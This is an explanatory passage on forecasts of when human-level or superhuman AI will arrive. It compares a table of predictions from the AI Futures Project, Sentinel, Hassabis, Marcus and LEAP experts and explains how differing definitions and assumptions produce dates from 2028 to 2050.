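| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
| Sentinel | November 2026 | Superhuman AI | About 2028, previously 2031 |
| Hassabis | Mid-2026 | AI with every human cognitive ability | 2030, give or take a year |
| Marcus | June 2026 | The same as Hassabis | Not this decade |
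| LEAP experts, median | April–May 2026 | AI that outperforms strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at limited cost | 2050, if before 2100 |

Definitions explain part of the gap between the first row and the last. The LEAP question requires an affordable commercial product that most of the panel accepts as AGI, while the AI Futures Project asks only what AI can do. The project's forecasts also assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible. The LEAP experts had to allow for regulation, war and deliberate delay. Delay is a real possibility, since Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September for the industry to slow down. The LEAP experts also answered before METR's report and that autumn's results in mathematics.

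It is hard to say how much of the gap between 2028 and 2050 comes from these differences, because that depends on how much one expects AI to speed up AI research. The AI Futures Project thinks that an AI able to replace the best researchers would quickly produce one that beats experts at nearly everything, so the choice of milestone changes its forecast by perhaps a year. For people who expect no such feedback, a small change in the definition can move the date by decades, as it did in AI Impacts' 2023 survey.

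Marcus says he shares Hassabis's demanding definition of AGI, but he objects to the date. In January, Hassabis said AGI was 5 to 10 years away, which means 2031 to 2036. By early June he was saying "2030 plus or minus a year". Marcus sided with the January forecast and wrote that AGI was not even close. Their disagreement is smaller than it sounds, because AGI in 2031 would fit both of Hassabis's forecasts and Marcus's.
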